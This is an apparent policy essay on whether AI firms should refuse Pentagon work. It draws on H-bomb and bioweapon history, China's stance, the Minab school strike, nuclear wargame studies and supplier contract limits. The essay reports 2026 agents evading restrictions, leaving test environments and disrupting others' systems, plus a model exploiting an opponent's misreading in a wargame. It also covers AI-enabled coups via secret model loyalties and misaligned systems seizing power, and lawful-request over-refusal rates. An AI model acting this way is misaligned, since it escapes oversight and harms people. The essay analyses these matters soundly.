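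McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. The commissioners sided with the advisers, three to two, against building it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one would be "intolerable", and that American restraint would not prevent it. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, could not see why Stalin would follow an American example of restraint, and Bundy found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason to expect it. On January 31, 1950, Truman met Acheson and two other officials for seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, they nodded, and he said, "we have no choice".

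The tests came in this order:

| Date | Country | What it exploded | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | "Mike", the first true hydrogen bomb design | 10 million tons of TNT |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | A bomb that got part of its energy from fusion | A few hundred thousand tons |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | "Bravo", a version that an aircraft could carry after small changes | 15 million tons |
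| November 1955 | Soviet Union | Its first true hydrogen bomb | A few million tons |

*Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) points out that the Soviets took three years to match the design of the American Mike device. The often-cited gap of about ten months, which makes Truman's decision look barely soon enough, is based on the Soviet device of 1953, which was a boosted atomic bomb.

### Would Stalin have held back?

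Andrei Sakharov is the best-placed witness against the advisers. He did more than any other physicist to design the Soviet bomb, and he later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on human rights. *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) quotes his 1989 judgment that Stalin and his security chief, Beria, already knew what the weapon could do and would not have given it up. Sakharov believed they would have seen an American halt as a trick or as "stupidity or weakness", and in either case would have pressed ahead to exploit it.

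The dates support him. A Soviet group had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1946. In the spring of 1948, a report from Klaus Fuchs, a spy who had worked at Los Alamos, prompted Stalin to speed up the work. That June, a year and a half before Truman's decision, the government drafted Sakharov and several colleagues to help.

The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1994 that the Soviet Union built its hydrogen bomb because it heard of Teller's project. This claim has some support, since Fuchs was reporting on American research to the Soviets. But if there was an arms spiral, it began with that early research, and a halt in 1950 would have come too late to prevent it.

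Sakharov's testimony is limited because he knew the weapons program from the inside but not Stalin's private deliberations, and because his view of the Soviet state had changed a great deal. AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution* describes his earlier "theory of symmetry", in which all governments are bad to a first approximation and all expand their influence under the guise of security. This theory is close to the spiral model. As a dissident, he decided it needed refinement, because he saw no symmetry between a normal cell and a cancer cell, but he still thought it contained much truth.

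American experts at the time also disagreed about Soviet intentions and abilities. In May 1952 the physicist Hans Bethe warned that a public American effort would "force the Russians even more" into building the bomb. Teller replied that the Soviets might already be well ahead. Gorelik thinks Teller was closer to the truth. Bethe was right on one point, though, because the design Fuchs had passed on was a dead end, and the Soviets didn't abandon it until the end of 1953.

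Bundy argues that the US government missed a chance when nobody developed Fermi and Rabi's idea into what he calls a thermonuclear test ban. Truman heard of only two options, to build the hydrogen bomb or to renounce it alone. A test ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, because neither country could be sure that it had a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and each could detect the other's tests from outside. The ban had to come before the first test. Sakharov also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's proposal, and Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted it. But Bundy faults the government for never trying to find out.

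Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, asked what the United States would have lost if it had held back from developing the hydrogen bomb and Stalin had not (York, 1975, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*). In his worst case, the Soviet program went exactly as it did in reality. The United States would have detected the partly thermonuclear test of August 1953 and started a crash program, with better computers than it had in 1950. York estimated that it would have tested its own hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956, within months of the Soviet one. In the meantime, it would have had a much larger stock of atomic bombs, including a design with the power of 500,000 tons of TNT.

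York thought American restraint would more likely have slowed the Soviets down. The Mike test showed them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to that design. Without the test, York thought, they would have needed until 1957 or 1958 to develop it. By then Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who took arms control more seriously than Truman and Stalin had, might have agreed to stop, though York put the odds of that at much less than even.

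If York is right, the advisers could have given good advice even if Sakharov was correct about Stalin. Bundy found York's technical argument persuasive but doubted that any president could have survived the political damage from an apparent Soviet breakthrough. That is a real drawback of restraint, and executives who refuse to supply the Pentagon could face a similar reaction after a military setback, even if their refusal did not contribute to it.

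### Biological weapons

The United States did hold back twenty years later. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons, ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, and confined further research to defense. He extended the ban to toxins the following February.

Nixon had practical reasons for giving up biological weapons. Germs are slow and unpredictable weapons, and the United States already had nuclear ones. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that the American program was showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. According to Nixon's speechwriter William Safire, the president said in private that the United States would respond to a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

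The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all signed. It banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. Within about two years Soviet leaders had created Biopreparat, an organization that passed for a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines while it developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The wider program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

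Western governments had clues about the program but no proof. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. The scale of the program became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992, and Meselson led the research that traced the Sverdlovsk deaths to the plant.

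Many people inside the Soviet program believed the Americans were cheating as well. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former weapons sites in the United States and found them abandoned or converted to other work.

American deception may have contributed to this disbelief. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false stories about a secret American program. If so, one part of the US government undermined the reassurance that another part had offered. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because the Soviet program dated from the 1920s and its scientists also wanted to exploit the new techniques of genetic engineering.

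The renunciation did not win any matching restraint from Moscow. Yet the United States seems to have lost little. It gave up weapons it did not expect to use, and the threat of nuclear retaliation still deterred a biological attack. It did lose some knowledge of what such weapons could do, and it was poorly prepared for the strains that Soviet laboratories were developing. In a major war, that ignorance could have led to many deaths. No attack came, but that doesn't prove the risk was small, because the country may have been partly lucky.

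### How far these cases apply to AI

Nuclear weapons limited the harm a cheating rival could do in 1969, and would probably have done so in 1950. They are less useful for deterring cyberattacks or an invasion of Taiwan, so a rival that exploits restraint on AI could probably do more harm than one that exploited restraint on biological weapons.

In both older cases, the government made the choice and could offer its restraint to Moscow as part of a bargain. AI companies have no authority to make promises for the United States. If they all refused to supply the Pentagon, the government would probably try to compel or replace them, so Beijing would have little reason to relax.

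Chinese officials might not believe the refusal. Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work, so officials may find it hard to imagine that American companies could turn down their own military. Reports that the National Security Agency had begun to use an Anthropic model after the government banned the company's products would add to their doubts.

Verification is also much harder for AI. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because a large nuclear test is almost impossible to hide. Adapting a chatbot to rank targets produces no fallout, and a military can run the model in a data center that also serves civilians. AI resembles biological weapons in this respect, since Biopreparat could hide them inside a drug industry.

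The 1949 report noted that the hydrogen bomb had no known civilian use, so the government could have stopped work on it without giving up anything else. If all AI developers refused military work, they would still keep building better models for civilian customers. If China exploited the gap, the developers could change their minds and deliver a current model to the military within weeks or months, so York's argument that the United States could catch up applies even more strongly to AI.

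York's other argument, that restraint would have kept useful clues from the Soviets, does not apply to AI. Chinese researchers already distill American models, and spies can steal a model's parameters as a file. Refusing to supply the Pentagon would not prevent either.

### Would China match a limit on military AI?

China has matched one limit that the United States adopted first. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 President Xi Jinping and President Biden jointly affirmed the same principle. The agreement has no means of verification, and the two sides probably gave up little by making it, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

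Efforts to agree on broader limits have gone worse. In February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a nonbinding call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague. At the next conference, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed document and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

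These votes are weak evidence about what China would do with its weapons, because the documents were not binding. But they count against the hope that China simply follows an American example, since China declined to sign both in 2024, when the United States signed, and in 2026, when the United States did not.

Chinese officials have spoken in favor of limits. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government called for prudence in the military use of AI and for human control of weapons. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticized the American military's use of AI and warned of a future like the one in *The Terminator*. Such statements are easy to make and embarrass a rival. Two months before the white paper, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large underwater drones at a military parade in Beijing.

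China's formal position on autonomous weapons also leaves it free to build many of them. In papers for the UN talks in Geneva, it has described unacceptable weapons as lethal, fully autonomous, indiscriminate, impossible to stop once launched, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few militaries would want a weapon with all those features. China could accept a ban on such weapons and still build most of the drones that worry American planners.

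The most promising limits are those that Chinese leaders would want even if they did not trust the United States. The Communist Party insists on absolute control of the army, so it has reason to distrust weapons that act without orders. A limit on AI in nuclear command, or on weapons that nobody can recall, would serve the Party's interests. A promise to keep advanced AI out of the army altogether would not serve them. No leading Chinese developer appears to have publicly refused to work with the army.

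An American developer that supplies the military but limits how its AI is used could support such an agreement by showing that a particular restriction is workable. But the US government would have to adopt that restriction itself before offering it to China, and since January 2026 the Pentagon's policy has been to remove suppliers' limits from its contracts.

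## How the US military could misuse advanced AI, and how likely that is

People who want AI developers to refuse military work mostly fear catastrophic misuse, meaning deliberate or reckless military use that causes mass death, nuclear escalation or the loss of democratic government. The military could kill large numbers of civilians by mistake or in disregard of the law. Bad advice from a model could push a crisis toward nuclear war. A president could use surveillance or force against Americans, and AI agents could do damage nobody ordered. Recent wars provide some evidence about mistaken killing. The evidence on the other dangers is mostly simulations, history and argument, so estimates of their likelihood are much less reliable.

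### Killing civilians

A mistaken strike can result from a database record made years earlier. An analyst records what a building is for, and targeting software such as Maven later uses that record to propose targets. Officers review the proposals, and a commander approves the strike. A false record passes through all these stages unless someone checks it against newer information, and a faster process leaves less time to check.

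On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Fragments and video pointed to Tomahawk missiles, which only the United States is known to have used in the war, according to Just Security. Amnesty International and the local prosecutor both put the death toll at 156, but a UN fact-finding mission later counted 157 dead, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

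The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the target "was a military objective". The United States had still not claimed responsibility in September (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Admiral Cooper had told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and Trump had said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

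The school building had once been part of a neighboring naval base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated the two by 2016, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the school a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, which was running the war. Analysts had noticed the change by 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database, according to a report by the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (2026) that relays American press accounts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. Pentagon investigators also blamed staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames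 AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

People disagree about how much AI is to blame for the strike. CCTV reports that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site, and retired general David Petraeus's view that a human made the final decision. These accounts are compatible, since a person can approve a target that software proposed from a bad record.

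Nobody outside the government knows whether a language model handled the Minab file, or whether a reviewer with more time would have caught the mistake. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late November.

We can't tell from one strike whether AI makes such mistakes more common. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) looks for a pattern in Somalia, where the military began using Maven's image recognition in December 2017. The monitoring group Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths there in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after (summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data*, 2026).

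The average therefore rose from 0.39 deaths per strike to 0.52. If it had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven may not have caused either increase. Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But the figures don't support the claim that AI made the campaign more careful.

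Image recognition can also get people killed when it is correct. According to Shabibi, during a 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. Maven was also often wrong. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions are probably more accurate.

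AI could also prevent some of these mistakes. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a soccer field at the Minab site. A program that compared every target with its latest picture might have caught the change, and could check thousands of sites in the first days of a war. Since the strike, Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. Such a check helps only if somebody has to act on the result. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's targeting platform contained alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and that officials bypassed them.

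Little of this depends on frontier AI. The strikes in Somalia and Syria came before the military used language models, and the Minab strike began with a bad database entry. An industry-wide refusal would therefore do little to stop mistaken strikes, and it might remove some of the better tools for catching errors.

Deliberate disregard of the law would be worse, because officials would not want to correct it. In September 2025 the military began attacking boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, that the administration said were carrying drugs. By early December the attacks had killed more than 80 people. Many legal scholars called them unlawful, but the Justice Department had advised that they were legal. There is no public evidence that AI chose the boats. But if the government's lawyers approved a campaign like this, a developer that had agreed to "any lawful use" would have no contractual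 ground to object to the use of its model in it.

In any large air war, more mistakes like Minab are close to certain, whether or not the military has frontier AI. Tens of thousands of deaths are much less likely. They would probably require either a policy of ignoring civilian harm or a target list so long that human review became a formality, and AI makes such a list easier to produce.

### Escalation to nuclear war

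Only the president can order the use of US nuclear weapons, and US policy keeps a human in control of that decision. AI is therefore more likely to cause a nuclear war by giving bad advice than by launching weapons itself. Suppose officers in a crisis over Taiwan ask a model what China will do next. The model mistakes a defensive move for preparations to attack and recommends striking Chinese missile bases first. The officers have little time, so they pass the recommendation to the president, who accepts it. China's leaders see missiles heading for bases that may hold nuclear weapons, and they launch nuclear weapons before they can be destroyed.

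*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) was an early test of how models behave in a crisis. In each simulation, a single model played all eight fictional countries, which chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, over 14 turns. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

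Kenneth Payne of King's College London built a longer test with newer models, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do, and then chose what it actually did. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

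In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic nuclear threat | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
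| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a model's move with a more violent one to imitate accidents. Gemini chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

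The most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons far more often when it faced a deadline. It used them 17% of the time in open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Testing it only without a deadline would have made it look cautious.

The rules encouraged some of this aggression. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. The briefing described one of the leaders as a dramatic risk-taker, and some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Payne had no human players for comparison and acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every result. Max Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in a 2024 study of a crisis between the United States and China. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive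 than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

Simulated games between models can show that a model is capable of choosing a nuclear attack, and that its caution may depend on how the problem is worded. The differences between models also matter because the Pentagon has just changed suppliers. But we can't use these games to estimate how likely a nuclear war is, because they leave out the officers who would read a model's advice and the president who would have to decide to follow it.

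The added risk is probably small but would still matter. As an invented example, suppose there is a 2% chance each year of a crisis in which leaders seriously consider using nuclear weapons, and AI advice raises the chance that they do so from 5% to 7%. The added risk is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 a year, or 1 in 2,500. AI could instead lower the risk if it gave leaders better warning or made them question a false alarm. An industry-wide refusal would leave officers with older models, whose advice may be no more cautious.

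### Surveillance and force against Americans

The US military has spied on Americans before. In 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, revealed that the Army had about a thousand plainclothes agents watching protesters and other civilians. Some of those civilians sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed their case five to four in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) because they could not show that the surveillance had done them any specific harm.

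With AI, a similar program would need far fewer people. Once a model had profiled the population from purchased data, officials could use it to list the organizers of a protest movement, then target them with tax audits, travel bans or arrests. Open-weight models can probably do much of this work, so an industry-wide refusal might make such a program slower and less accurate without preventing it.

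A more extreme danger is that a leader could use AI to seize power without relying on people who might refuse to help, as Amodei fears. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Such AI could replace many of the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation a coup now requires, so a small group that controlled it could take power.

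Security forces can help stop a power grab by refusing to cooperate. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament, but many of them avoided using force, and lawmakers voted down martial law within hours.

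Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves personally, someone could build a secret loyalty into a widely used model, or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* lists the leaders of frontier AI projects as likely plotters, along with heads of state and military officials. This complicates the case for refusing, because if no leading developer supplied the military, a president would find it harder to stage such a coup, but a few executives would still control the strongest models and the government would be less able to resist them.

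The argument depends on machines that the US military does not yet have in large numbers. People still have to arm, fuel and repair drones, and holding a city takes troops on the ground. For now, many of these people could refuse to take part. This objection gets weaker as robots improve, and it applies less to a coup carried out mainly by hacking and controlling government computers.

One could also object that soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. Chinese troops killed hundreds of people in Beijing in 1989, even though at least one general had refused to lead his men against the protesters. A model trained to reject unlawful orders might refuse more consistently than a frightened soldier. But the military could retrain the model to obey, and doing so once would be enough to change every copy.

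A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* at the web forum LessWrong argues that anyone who attempted such a coup would probably "make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power." This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and the result could be worse than an ordinary dictatorship.

An AI-enabled military coup in the United States seems unlikely in the next few years, because it would still need the help of many people. Unlawful surveillance is considerably more likely, since the military has done it before with much cruder tools and its victims may never find out.

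### Agents that exceed their orders

In 2026, AI agents at several companies got around restrictions, left their test environments or interfered with other people's systems, usually while trying to complete a task. These incidents happened in tests and internal use, not in military operations.

An AI agent ordered to map an enemy's computer network might break into a system it was locked out of, because that would help it finish the map, and accidentally disable part of a power grid. The enemy would see an attack and have no way of knowing that nobody ordered it. Payne's games recreated this problem. When an accident made a move more violent, only the side that made the move knew it was an accident. Some models then tried to exploit the opponent's misunderstanding. One GPT-5.2 player reasoned that its accident had opened a "madman" window, in which the opponent might believe it would escalate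 unpredictably.

Malware has spread beyond its target even without AI. In 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine, and it crippled companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. An AI agent that can find new ways into systems by itself could be harder to contain.

Deploying such agents before anyone can reliably control them would be reckless, and therefore misuse, even if nobody intended the damage. Minor accidents are likely if the military uses agents widely. Whether one becomes a catastrophe depends mostly on what the agent has access to, which commanders can limit. An industry-wide refusal could increase this risk, because the military would probably switch to open-weight models in which Gray Swan found more cheating than in the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

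### The safeguards, and how they have changed

Much of this conduct is already illegal, but somebody inside the government has to apply the law. The law of war bans attacks on civilians and requires armies to take feasible precautions to protect them. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars federal troops from enforcing civilian law, and the Fourth Amendment limits searches. Countries also carry out legal reviews of new weapons, and Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues argue in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that these reviews should cover software that helps commanders make decisions.

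Military lawyers advise commanders on which strikes are legal. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks. In November 2025 NBC News reported that the senior lawyer at the command carrying out the boat strikes had considered them unlawful, and that officials had gone ahead anyway. Commanders can still get honest legal advice, but lawyers who give it have more reason to fear for their careers.

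The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste and misconduct. In January 2025, Trump fired Robert Storch, who held that post, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. A judge later ruled the firings illegal but did not reinstate the officials. The office still has some independence. In December 2025, for example, it criticized Hegseth for sharing details of a planned attack in Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app.

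Other staff focused on preventing harm to civilians. *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cut their numbers, scrapped a database, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. This is the best-documented loss among the safeguards, because investigators named staff cuts as one cause of the Minab strike. NPR reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon was exploring whether to restore part of the program.

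The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, though people often think it does. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, once before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

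The directive also has large gaps. It covers weapons, not programs that only recommend targets, so it would not have applied to Maven's part in the Minab strike. It also expressly excludes cyber tools, so it would not govern an agent that breaks into a foreign network. Because the directive is a department policy and not a statute, a defense secretary can rewrite it, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could probably waive it. Congress has required the Pentagon to report any changes to the directive, but not to get approval for them.

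Courts protect people in the United States much better than people abroad. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in the Chicago area while a legal challenge continued. But in 2010 the D.C. Circuit dismissed a suit by the owners of a Sudanese medicine factory that the United States had bombed in 1998, because it considered the choice of target a political question that courts can't decide. The families of the children killed in Minab would probably face the same obstacle if they sued.

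Congress can still force some disclosure. It requires the Pentagon to report each year on civilian harm, and in the August 2026 report the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). But the report came more than a year after the strikes. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that after a strike gravely harms civilians, nothing requires the military to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

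Congress could impose such a rule by law and extend the reviews under directive 3000.09 to targeting software and cyber agents. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urged Congress in October to include limits on military AI in the fiscal 2027 defense bill.

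## Do limits set by suppliers prevent misuse?

Until Congress passes such rules, the main limits on military AI beyond existing law are the ones suppliers set. These limits prevent misuse only if they bind. A developer can write them into the contract, train them into the model, or use its own staff and software to watch for breaches. For any of these limits to bind, somebody has to notice a breach and be able to stop it, and the Pentagon must not be able to drop the limit when it becomes inconvenient.

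### What the contracts bar

Anthropic's two limits banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even where the law allowed them. OpenAI announced similar limits when it made its own deal. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

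The limits in the contract language on the same page are much narrower. The contract lets the Pentagon use the model for "all lawful purposes". The model may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where the law or Pentagon policy "requires human control". The Pentagon may not use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the surveillance laws and orders the contract names.

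A ban that applies only to acts the law already forbids adds little to the law. It still permits the legal acts that the supplier wanted to prevent, which were the reason for having a limit. The supplier gains only a right to cancel the contract if the Pentagon breaks the law.

The second group is large. Federal agencies can buy data about Americans from companies and analyze it in bulk, according to *All Lawful Use*, a guest post on Astral Codex Ten by anonymous readers who consulted a national security lawyer. The main exception is some phone location data, which the Supreme Court protected in 2018. Agencies can also keep Americans' messages they picked up while spying on foreigners, and later search them for a particular person. The post found no statute specifically about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon directive sets a standard of "appropriate" human judgment, which the government calls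 "a flexible term", so the Pentagon decides what is appropriate for the weapons it wants to use.

OpenAI changed the surveillance terms after a public backlash. The wording it announced on March 2 prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased personal data. This is an improvement because it bars something the law permits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new language but had not yet formally signed it. The addition still opens with "Consistent with applicable laws". It also covers only intentional surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that it does not cover messages its agencies gathered by accident. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought the update answered the open questions about legal surveillance, but TechRadar quoted him as saying that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs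 or intelligence agencies".

OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement. The contract language that OpenAI published does not include this assurance. The assurance may also not cover US Cyber Command, which is not an intelligence agency but has long shared a commander with the NSA. Poulson reports that OpenAI won a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command.

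The parties could also disagree about which version of the law applies. OpenAI says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. The Astral Codex Ten post calls this a highly unusual reading, because the clause that permits "all lawful purposes" refers to "applicable law" without a date. The contract does specify the January 25, 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that on June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered Hegseth to update that directive within 90 days. If the new version were looser, OpenAI could insist on the old one, while the Pentagon could cite the "all lawful purposes" clause.

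Much less is public about the other suppliers. Google and SpaceX, which now supplies xAI's Grok, agreed in May to deploy their models "for lawful operational use". Google's contract reportedly adds that its models "should not" serve certain purposes, wording that is usually weaker in a contract than "shall not". Nobody has published xAI's terms.

| Supplier | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
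|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Bans mass surveillance, even if legal | Bans fully autonomous lethal use, even if legal |
| OpenAI, first wording | Bans "unconstrained monitoring", as defined by existing law | Bans independent control only where law or policy requires a human |
| OpenAI, after March 2 | Also bans deliberate monitoring with purchased data | No announced change |
| Google, as reported | "Should not" serve mass surveillance | "Should not" serve such weapons without appropriate human oversight |
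| xAI | No known limit beyond the law | No known limit beyond the law |

### Enforcing a contract from outside

A supplier can enforce a clause only if it finds out about a breach. Amodei said in June 2026 that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. He would have known just as little about a strike that broke Anthropic's limits. Pentagon staff and the contractors who run the platforms are best placed to see a breach, but neither group has much reason to report it to the supplier.

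A supplier that does learn of a breach can cancel the contract, which is the remedy OpenAI gives, but cancelling may not end the misuse soon. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026) reports that after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, the military kept using it to process targets in the Iran war because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove. If the government's own order took months to carry out, a supplier's termination notice would probably not work faster. A supplier that cancelled would also risk being designated a supply chain risk, now that the appeals court in Washington has upheld that designation against a company that would not drop its contract terms.

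The Pentagon cannot change a signed contract without the developer's consent, but unless the other leading developers insist on the same clause, it can threaten to take its business elsewhere.

Contract clauses still have some effect, because many officials would rather not break an agreement, and government lawyers read the terms before a new program starts. By Michael's account, he asked Anthropic about exceptions for missile and drone defense. The Pentagon then spent months trying to remove two clauses that it could have quietly ignored, which suggests that its officials expected to have to follow them. Clauses are therefore most useful against careless or routine overreach, and least useful against leaders who have decided to secretly spy on their opponents, which is the misuse that supporters of refusal fear most.

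### A model that refuses

A developer can also train the model to refuse certain requests. This limit does not depend on what the developer can see, because the model processes every request, including those on classified networks.

The argument for such training is that a model could restrain a leader as soldiers do when they refuse unlawful orders. Astral Codex Ten argues that fear of such refusals restrains would-be dictators even when nobody disobeys. Anthropic's "constitution", published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It says that just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help with "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself asks.

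But Anthropic wrote that document for its general models, and says that some specialized models don't fully fit it. The company told Time that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri, a law professor, considers this an extraordinary admission, because it means the passage about the soldier does not govern the models the military uses. Claude Gov might still refuse to help a president attack protesters, since Anthropic may have trained similar refusals into it, but the public has no way to check.

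Commanders have good reasons to dislike refusals. Suppose, for illustration, that officers send a model 100,000 requests, one of them unlawful, and that the model refuses 99% of unlawful requests and 0.1% of lawful ones. It will almost certainly refuse the unlawful request, but it will also refuse about 100 lawful ones. When unlawful requests are rare enough, nearly every refusal is a mistake. Some of those mistakes could get people killed, which is what Michael feared when he imagined Claude refusing in the middle of a raid.

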